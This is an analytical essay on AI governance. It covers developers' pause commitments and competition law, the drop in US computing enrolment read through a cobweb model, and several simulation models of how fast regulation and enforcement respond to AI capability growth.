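In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It argued in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but every company can use it, so voluntary promises become weaker as competition increases.

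Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days in Anthropic's new promise inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would lead to dangerously capable AI, in which case the waits would delay it by at most 84 days.

An agreement among competitors could mean that no company has to pause before its rivals, but it may be illegal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not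 need to wait for one. A waiting period set by law would largely avoid the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford auditors and constant monitoring more easily than small ones. Anthropic's shares also rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei published the plan, so investors do not seem to have expected it to cost the company much.

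Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. A wait that covers only models well ahead of earlier ones mostly restricts the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted friendly regulation would usually ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits.

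A law in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail, he wants the companies to resume slowly. So far, the two governments' furthest step has been a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

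## Computing degrees and the training cycle

Students have to choose a degree while companies and governments are still debating whether to slow AI. In the United States, many have stopped choosing computing. Students can overcorrect, as regulators can, because they start work several years after choosing a subject.

### The fall in enrolment

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, computing enrolment fell by 12.4 per cent at American four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent in graduate programmes, while enrolment in health degrees grew at all three levels (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Only about 46 per cent of institutions had sent in data by October (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026), and the final figures are due in January.

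Enrolment had already fallen in 2025. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports a fall of 8.1 per cent at four-year colleges that year, which together with the 2026 fall makes about 19.5 per cent over two years. The National Student Clearinghouse reported a fall of 14.0 per cent among graduate students in 2025, which brings their two-year fall to about 23 per cent. Both two-year totals are approximate because the set of colleges probably differs between reports.

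The decline follows a long boom. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), four-year computer science programmes had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. If enrolment fell a further 12.4 per cent this year, it is now about 181,000, still about a fifth higher than in 2018.

Total enrolment includes several classes, so it changes more slowly than the number of new students. Suppose the students of 2024 formed four equal classes of 58,000, and nobody changed subject after starting. The total then fell by about 26,000 in each of the next two years. Since a class of 58,000 left each year, each new class must have had only about 32,000 students, 45 per cent fewer. Even if later classes don't shrink, the total will keep falling until 2028, when it reaches about 129,000.

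Some older students also switched out of computing, so new classes probably shrank by less than this. But MarketWatch reports a similar drop at Carleton College in Minnesota, where students choose a major by the end of their second year. Its final-year class has 73 computer science majors, and the class below has 34.

### The job market that students see

About 7.1 per cent of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates are unemployed, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. Part of the reason is that the number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, so unemployment could have risen even if employers had kept hiring at the same rate.

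*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) ranks college majors by how much of their graduates' usual work AI can do. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, graduates in the most exposed majors became five percentage points less likely to find work at first. Their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, about as much as for people who graduate into a large recession. Half of the fall came from lower pay within the industries that usually hire them, and the rest from graduates taking jobs in lower-paid industries such as restaurants and shops. The effects shrink as careers go on, but there is not yet enough data to show whether they disappear.

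Payroll records show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11 per cent from November 2022, while in other occupations it grew by 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent below what it might have been had it grown at the same rate as in the others. The shortfall was 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often.

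Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole shortfall. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 points to 9 when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. But the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, so a slump in the technology industry alone can't explain it.

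### Reasons other than AI

Job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Higher interest rates then slowed hiring, and layoffs left new graduates competing with experienced workers. Learning News reports that computer science graduates earned about $19,000 more than mechanical engineers from the same university in 2016, but less than $10,000 more in 2024. Students are responding to this smaller pay advantage and to a greater risk of not finding a job.

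The drop in graduate enrolment has separate causes. Michigan Public (2026) links a fall in international students, mostly on master's courses, to visa restrictions and cancelled research funding. New limits on student loans also took effect this year, though the Clearinghouse can't yet tell whether they reduced enrolment. The decline extends beyond computing. New full-time graduate enrolment in science, engineering and health fell by about 10 per cent between 2024 and 2025 (Quinn, 2026).

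Some undergraduates have moved to neighbouring subjects. Specialised programmes in fields such as AI, robotics and cybersecurity had more than 35,000 students in 2025, up from a few hundred in 2020, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. That is more than the 26,000 students four-year computer science programmes lost in 2025, but the gain took five years.

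Students also don't seem to be avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no such pattern. Orr and colleagues rank engineering among the most exposed majors, yet engineering enrolment is growing. Students may be reacting more to layoffs and headlines about programmers than to careful estimates of what AI will do.

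### The cobweb model

The cobweb model is a standard economic model of markets in which supply takes years to respond to prices. When pork is expensive, for example, farmers breed more pigs, the price collapses when all the pigs reach the market together, and farmers then breed too few. In "A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers" (1976), Richard Freeman found that more students entered engineering when starting salaries were high, and that the larger classes pushed salaries down when they graduated.

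Suppose that 100,000 people graduate in computing each year and start on $80,000. Every extra 1,000 graduates lower starting pay by $500, and every extra $1,000 of starting pay attracts 1,600 more students, who graduate four years later. Suppose AI then permanently reduces employers' demand, so that a class of 100,000 would start on only $62,000. The market would balance at 84,000 graduates a year, starting on $70,000.

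When pay drops by $18,000 to $62,000, 28,800 fewer students choose computing if they look only at current pay. Pay stays at $62,000 until the four classes already in college have graduated. The next class has only 71,200 graduates, and this scarcity raises their pay to $76,400, which attracts too many students again.

| Years after demand falls | Graduates a year, everyone looks at today's pay | Starting pay | Graduates a year, half look ahead | Starting pay |
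|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 100,000 | $62,000 | 100,000 | $62,000 |
| 4 to 7 | 71,200 | $76,400 | 79,400 | $72,300 |
| 8 to 11 | 94,200 | $64,900 | 85,300 | $69,300 |
| 12 to 15 | 75,800 | $74,100 | 83,600 | $70,200 |

A thousand extra graduates lower pay by $500, which deters 800 students from enrolling and makes the class graduating four years later that much smaller, so each swing is 80 per cent as large as the last. If each $1,000 attracted 2,500 students instead of 1,600, the swings would grow. Students ignore the classes ahead of them and the other applicants who have seen the same salaries, just as beer-game players forget the orders already on their way.

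In the last two columns, half the students correctly predict what they will earn when they graduate, and the cycle almost disappears. Enrolment falls in both versions, as it should when demand has fallen, but the students who look only at today's pay cut it too far.

### Do students look ahead?

*The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) challenged Freeman's account. Its model, which QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model* describes, tracks the total number of engineers as well as new students. In the model, students compare the pay they expect over a whole career, not just the latest starting salary. Pay also depends on the total number of working engineers, and one large class adds only a little to that number, so pay is steadier than in the example above.

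According to a summary by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about what students expect. In one, students looked only at current wages, as in the cobweb model, while in others they used past wages, future wages or both. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead, so the number of engineers should swing less than Freeman's model implies. They also found enrolment "remarkably sensitive to career prospects".

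Two features of the present case bring it closer to Freeman's model. Firms are cutting back on beginners while keeping experienced staff, so the size of the graduating class may matter more to a new graduate than the total number of programmers. Today's students also have no precedent for AI that can program, whereas the students Ryoo and Rosen studied were forecasting a profession that had been through earlier booms and slumps. Looking ahead therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

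### Overreaction or good forecast

The case for an overreaction rests partly on precedent. Computer science enrolment also boomed and collapsed around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s, then recovered. Aaron Reed, the chief executive of Neumont University in Utah, says falling enrolment and renewed demand "could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates". Neumont teaches computing, so he has a financial interest in renewed demand. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, makes a better-supported argument. She says that employers want people who can check an AI's work, which takes experience, and that if firms don't hire beginners now, they will lack mid-career staff in a few years.

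Students may instead have judged the market well. The shortfall in young workers' employment has widened for at least a year, and it is worst in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs's analysis suggests students who choose nursing over computer science are acting rationally. The boom may also have been the mistake. If colleges were producing too many programmers by 2024, a fall of a fifth brings them closer to balance.

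Students may even have reacted too little. A student who starts in 2026 will graduate in 2030, and if AI keeps taking over programming work, there will be fewer jobs by then than today's figures suggest. A class that looks too small for demand in 2026 could therefore be too large when it graduates.

Some data could distinguish the first two readings.

| Evidence | If students overreacted | If they forecast correctly |
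|---|---|---|
| Entry-level hiring, compared with the number of graduates | Rises sharply as classes shrink | Stays low or recovers slightly |
| Starting pay for the classes of 2028 to 2030 | Climbs well above that of similar degrees | Settles below its old lead |
| Pay of mid-career programmers, compared with beginners | Rises as experienced staff become scarce | Changes little |
| New students once the small classes have graduated | Jump back up | Stay level |

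The hiring figures will come first, because payroll data arrive monthly and the other data take years. Colleges could help by publishing the number of new computing students separately from total enrolment. Surveying applicants about what they expect to earn at graduation would directly test whether they look ahead.

### What changes the length of the cycle

Shorter training weakens the cycle. Georgia Tech studied what the telecoms company AT&T wanted, trained students for a month before their internships there, and plans to extend the scheme. Students in other subjects also increasingly want to learn some computing (ABC News, *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science*, 2026), and some of them could move into programming if pay rose. Late choices of degree subject also weaken the cycle. Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford* that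 the university awarded almost 14 per cent fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than the year before, so the smaller numbers are already reaching employers.

Immigration has also let employers hire engineers without waiting for students to graduate. According to an appendix to a National Academies report, after the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers could adjust the number of engineers within about a year. The Trump administration is seeking to raise the visa fee to over $100,000, and many of the smaller firms now hiring have no staff who have dealt with visas. A future shortage may therefore last longer than it would have ten years ago.

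Colleges lengthen the cycle when they build or cut capacity late. In 2018, Dartmouth College planned a $200 million expansion to house computer science, which opened in 2022, a year after the number of majors peaked. Departments that hired teachers in a hurry around 2023 now have too many. Temporary teachers are the easiest to dismiss, while permanent professors are hard to move to other subjects. Keeping those professors is expensive now, but it preserves the ability to teach if students return. A college that closed its department would first have to recruit staff and rebuild courses, adding years to the students' own delay, as slow factories did in the laboratory booms.

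The longest part of the training happens after graduation. A firm that wants a programmer with five years' experience in 2031 needs someone to have hired that person in 2026, and a one-month course can't replace those five years.

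## Simulations of AI governance

Economists can test the cobweb model against decades of enrolment and salary figures, but AI regulation has no comparable record, so a few researchers have started to simulate it.

### An earlier law or a faster one

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, asks whether a government gains more by starting a law earlier or by phasing it in faster. The model, called SIAM, has two S-shaped curves that run from 0 to 1, one for technology and one for the law. Time t is in years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The technology curve is

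S(t) = 1 / (1 + 4^(1−t)).

In Kim's simulation, technology stands at 0.2 when ChatGPT comes out, 0.5 after one year and 0.8 after two. The yearly growth factor of 4 comes from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months. Kim does not explain why technology should be halfway to its maximum after exactly one year.

The law's coverage is

I(t) = 1 / (1 + 81^((L + D/2 − t)/D)),

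where L is the time until the law enters into force and D is the length of its rollout. The 81 makes coverage rise from 10 per cent at the start of the rollout to 90 per cent at the end. For the EU AI Act, Kim sets L at 1.67 years and D at two years, as the original timetable had it. Coverage then reaches half after 2.67 years.

The "social burden" is the area between the curves while technology is ahead. Starting a year earlier cuts it by 64.2 per cent, and halving the rollout cuts it by 30.3 per cent. Kim calls this a high-precision simulation with N = 10,001, but N is the number of time points at which the program evaluates the curves, not a sample size.

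The result can be estimated without a simulation. When two S-shaped curves end at the same ceiling, the area between them is the distance between their midpoints. Here that is 1.67 years, or 1.51 without the small part before ChatGPT's release. The law's midpoint is L + D/2, so starting a year earlier moves it by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it by half a year. The expected cuts in the area are therefore 1/1.51, or 66 per cent, and 0.5/1.51, or 33 per cent, which is nearly what the simulation gives.

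Kim published the code, so it is easy to change an assumption and see what happens to the two figures.

| Change to the model | Burden cut by starting a year earlier | Burden cut by halving the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 30% |
| Only half of technology's growth affects society | 80% | 13% |
| The law takes effect all at once, at the end of the rollout | 38% | 38% |
| The rollout lasts four years, as the Act's now does | 38% | 40% |
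| Burden is technology times the share the law does not cover | 48% | 29% |
| The same, and technology has no ceiling | 76% | 73% |

Kim's two strategies reach 90 per cent coverage on the same date. Starting earlier does better only because it covers more before that date, and this advantage disappears if the law applies in one step. In the four-year case, halving the rollout saves two years instead of one, which is enough to match starting a year earlier.

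The ceiling on technology matters even more. In SIAM, technology reaches 90 per cent of its maximum in mid-2025, but by METR's measure, the longest software tasks that models could complete grew at least sevenfold between August 2025 and May 2026. The last row uses a different measure of burden from Kim's, which fails without a ceiling because technology soon outgrows coverage, which cannot exceed 1.

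Neither strategy in the table is the right comparison when technology grows without a ceiling and the rollout takes four years. Late in the rollout, the uncovered share shrinks about threefold a year while technology quadruples, so uncovered use grows by about a third every year. Starting earlier only postpones this, and coverage catches up only if the rollout takes less than about 3.2 years. This is an extreme case because it assumes that the last few per cent of coverage arrive gradually, as they may where a law exempts systems already on the market.

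SIAM also has no feedback. Technology does not prompt the law, and the law does not slow technology or change how people use it. So nothing in the model can overshoot, and a premature law does no harm. A law that began five years before ChatGPT would reduce the burden to zero, regardless of its contents. In reality, the Act would have had to enter into force in August 2023 to be a year earlier, four months before the Parliament and the governments agreed on its text.

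Of two laws that finish their rollout on the same date, the one that started earlier is at least as good, because it has covered at least as much at every point before then. Kim uses this to recommend quick guidelines ahead of a perfect statute, which is reasonable if the guidelines work. The model does not account for how hard it is to save a year at either end, so its two-to-one ratio gives a government little help. Kim warns that the percentages illustrate a structure and are not predictions.

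### From capability to regulation and back

WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, describe a much larger model that does have feedback. They built it in 2026 at AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research projects, and published it in June. It has four main groups of loops:

- AI capabilities help researchers build better AI and attract investment, which is a reinforcing loop.
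- Safety research also uses better AI, and it improves people's ability to control the systems. But the same capabilities make a misaligned system more dangerous.
- Growing capabilities cause present harms and raise fears of future ones. Both feed public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capabilities. This is the balancing loop on which a pause depends.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies obstruct it. Lobbying is itself part of a reinforcing loop, because faster growth pays for more of it.

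WillPetillo and colleagues also built a small model in which a limiter responds to the gap between itself and a growing capacity. They report that the shape of the growth curve depends only on how fast the limiter responds to the gap compared with how fast the capacity accelerates. Growth stops if the limiter is faster, is linear if the two rates are equal, and is exponential if the limiter is slower.

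Two equations reproduce all of this. Let C be the capacity and M the limiter, and let both respond to the gap between them:

C' = a(C − M) and M' = k(C − M).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives g' = (a − k)g for the gap g. If k is larger than a, the gap shrinks toward zero, and capacity levels off at its starting value plus a/(k − a) times the starting gap. If k equals a, the gap stays the same and capacity rises steadily. If k is smaller than a, the gap grows without limit.

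This equation describes a gap that grows by itself and leaves out the delay. With the delay included, the limiter responds to the gap as it was τ months ago. In the table, capacity starts at 100 with no limiter in place, and an unlimited gap doubles every six months, so a is 0.116.

| Response strength k | No delay | Four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Capacity keeps growing | Capacity keeps growing |
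| 0.25 | Levels off at 186 | Peaks at 237 in month 11, then settles at 186 |
| 0.40 | Levels off at 141 | Reaches 201 in month 8, then swings more and more widely |

The limiter must be faster, but that is not enough, because with a delay the response can also be too strong.

Capacity falls back in the right-hand column because the equations let it shrink whenever the limiter is ahead of it. Published model weights do not shrink this way, so the peak matters for them, and the stronger response gives the lower first peak. That peak is final only if regulators do not loosen the rules once the gap has closed.

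The larger model gives another reason k may be small. WillPetillo and colleagues found that the path from capability to regulation has many steps, each with some loss and delay. Suppose a response would have a strength of 0.4 without losses and depends on four steps: someone reports an incident, the public worries, politicians feel pressure, and a legislature acts. If each step passes on 70 per cent of what it receives, the response's strength falls to 0.4 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.10, which is too weak.

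They suggest that an overreaction at one step could make up for losses at the others. If the public passes on 150 per cent instead of 70, the strength is 0.21, and the response works even with a four-month delay. If it passes on 300 per cent, the strength is 0.41, which is too high for that delay. They also argue that transparency laws, which may look weak, could matter if they shorten the time governments take to respond to an incident. This approach is safer because a shorter delay widens the range of strengths that work.

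*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reaches a similar condition by modelling the people who review what AI produces. If reviewers can handle three times the present load, the load doubles every year, and reviewing capacity grows by 20 per cent a year, the load exceeds their capacity after ln 3 / (ln 2 − ln 1.2), or about 2.2 years. Doubling the number of reviewers once delays this by another 1.4 years. Capacity must grow at least as fast as the load to avoid the problem altogether. The two models have different subjects but agree because both compare one growth rate with another, so their agreement follows from arithmetic and shouldn't count as independent evidence about AI.

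*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them as an equation, but notes that neither has an agreed scale. It adds that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than needed. The small model, however, counts any gap above zero as a problem.

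WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 for capabilities means full artificial general intelligence, and they say that many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. The model replaces rare accidents that make headlines with a smooth rate of incidents. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings to see which results change, because they lacked time and suitable tools.

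They also changed the model's logic whenever it produced an outcome they found implausible. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it means that a plausible-looking graph from the finished model is not evidence for anything. They largely acknowledge this and treat the output mainly as a consistency check. The small model provides a theorem, and the large one provides a list of links that someone would have to measure, which I think is useful.

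### Enforcement that runs on old information

The institution in Itkin's model of delayed repression punishes people according to how many broke the rules some time ago. Let x be the share who break the rules. Then

x'(t) = x(1 − x)·[G − P·p(x(t−τ))],

where G is what a person gains by breaking the rules, P is the cost of being punished, and p is the chance of punishment. That chance follows another S-shaped curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1 around a threshold. Its sharpness, s, sets how abruptly the institution switches from tolerance to punishment.

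The share stops changing when the expected punishment equals the gain, so p = G/P. In Itkin's main example G is 2, P is 7, s is 10 and the threshold is 0.72. The balance comes when 63 per cent of people break the rules and each has a 29 per cent chance of punishment. It holds as long as the delay is shorter than

τ_c = π / (2·s·G·x(1 − x)·(1 − G/P)),

with x at its balance value. This is the π/2 limit for a gap that does not grow, written in terms of the model's own quantities. For these numbers it gives 0.47 units of time, where rule-breaking that is rare and unpunished would double every 0.35.

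Greater sharpness (s) shortens the tolerable delay because the institution responds more strongly to the same information, and so makes larger mistakes when that information is out of date. If the share of rule-breakers rises five points above the balance, the chance of punishment rises from 29 to 40 per cent with s = 10, and from 29 to 52 per cent with s = 20. The critical delay is 0.88 with s = 5, 0.47 with s = 10 and 0.25 with s = 20.

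Itkin simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps, agents chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities, reactive agents responded only to the latest alarm level, and learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each choice had worked. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls runaway.

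| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run is called "runaway" if the share of radical agents passed 40 per cent at some point in its second half. The term is misleading because the average share over that half never exceeded 30 per cent in any such run, so the swings are large but stay within bounds.

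The runaway rates depend on the share of radicals Itkin chose as the threshold. With a delay of 20 steps, the rate for reactive agents is 100 per cent at a threshold of 30 per cent and 64 per cent at a threshold of 50 per cent. The three kinds of agent ranked in the same order at every threshold Itkin tried, and on a more densely connected network. Sharper enforcement also increased runaway in the simulation. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway rose from 16 per cent of runs at the gentlest setting to 64 per cent at the sharpest, with half of the increase between s = 7 and s = 10.

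Assuming a single fixed delay is cautious. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) proves that, near the balance point, a system with a delay spread over time is stable whenever the same system with a fixed delay equal to the average is stable. The proof covers nearly all the spreads one would expect in practice. Real institutions take different lengths of time to handle different cases, so they should tolerate an average delay at least as long as Itkin's formula allows.

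Itkin's advice that institutions prefer gradual responses does not carry over easily to AI governance. It comes from a model in which rule-breaking has a natural equilibrium and the only drawback of a gentle response is that it takes longer. In the small capacity-and-limiter model, by contrast, a stronger response is always better, because that model includes growth but no delay. With both growth and delay, the strength of the response has a lower and an upper limit, and whether a regulator should be bolder or gentler depends on where it is in that range.

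There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the model to AI companies. A handful of developers train the most advanced AI systems, so their behaviour will not average out the way that of 240 agents does. Developers can also remember past penalties and lobby for weaker ones. The model leaves out accidents that cannot be undone, so a swing that stays within bounds may still be disastrous if it includes one irreversible release.

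Faster enforcement would also not make enforcement more accurate. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) adds a filter that sometimes mistakes useful content for dangerous content. When these mistakes became more common, the total value the population produced hardly changed, but a measure of harm to the few people who connect separate communities more than doubled. This harm was largely independent of the swings caused by delay, so a regulator with both problems has to fix both.

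### Data that could calibrate the models

None of the three models has numbers fitted to how an AI regulator behaved, apart from the two dates that Kim took from the Act. Research on social media shows what a calibrated version might look like. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, took the posting and removal dates of more than 500,000 illegal posts on five platforms in 2024 from a public database that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. They put the measured delays into a simulation of how posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts.

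In the simulation, removing illegal posts within hours greatly reduced how many people saw them. Once the average delay passed about two weeks, as was typical for most platforms, removal made almost no difference. Platforms label fewer than 1 per cent of their removals as illegal content, so the sample may be unusual, and the simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as any others. However, the delay, which is the central number, is taken from records rather than assumed.

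The nearest equivalent for AI is a list of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Incidents involving self-driving cars were reported after an average of 170 days. An ability that doubles every four months grows 2.6-fold in that time, before anyone has begun to decide how to respond.

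The counts are hard to interpret because a rise in reports may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Abraham and colleagues could separate these explanations for self-driving cars because California makes companies report both collisions and miles driven. For most kinds of AI, nobody publishes a comparable measure of use. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the level of risk, and that panels of experts should use the data as evidence to judge what stage each kind of harm has reached.

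Data on responses to AI harms are also starting to accumulate. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies the responses described in 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. Lawsuits, regulatory orders and settlements usually become public, but companies' internal repairs often do not, so the collection probably overstates the delay between harm and response and understates how often anyone responds.

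Simulations of AI governance lack an estimate of k, the strength of the response. Covid-19 modellers could estimate it from many waves in many places, but OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are too few for that, and each followed a different kind of failure. A regulator could begin to collect the data by recording, for every serious incident, when it happened, when the regulator learned of it, how severe it was, and what restriction followed and when. The regulator could also use these records to measure each part of the response delay separately and see which part to shorten.
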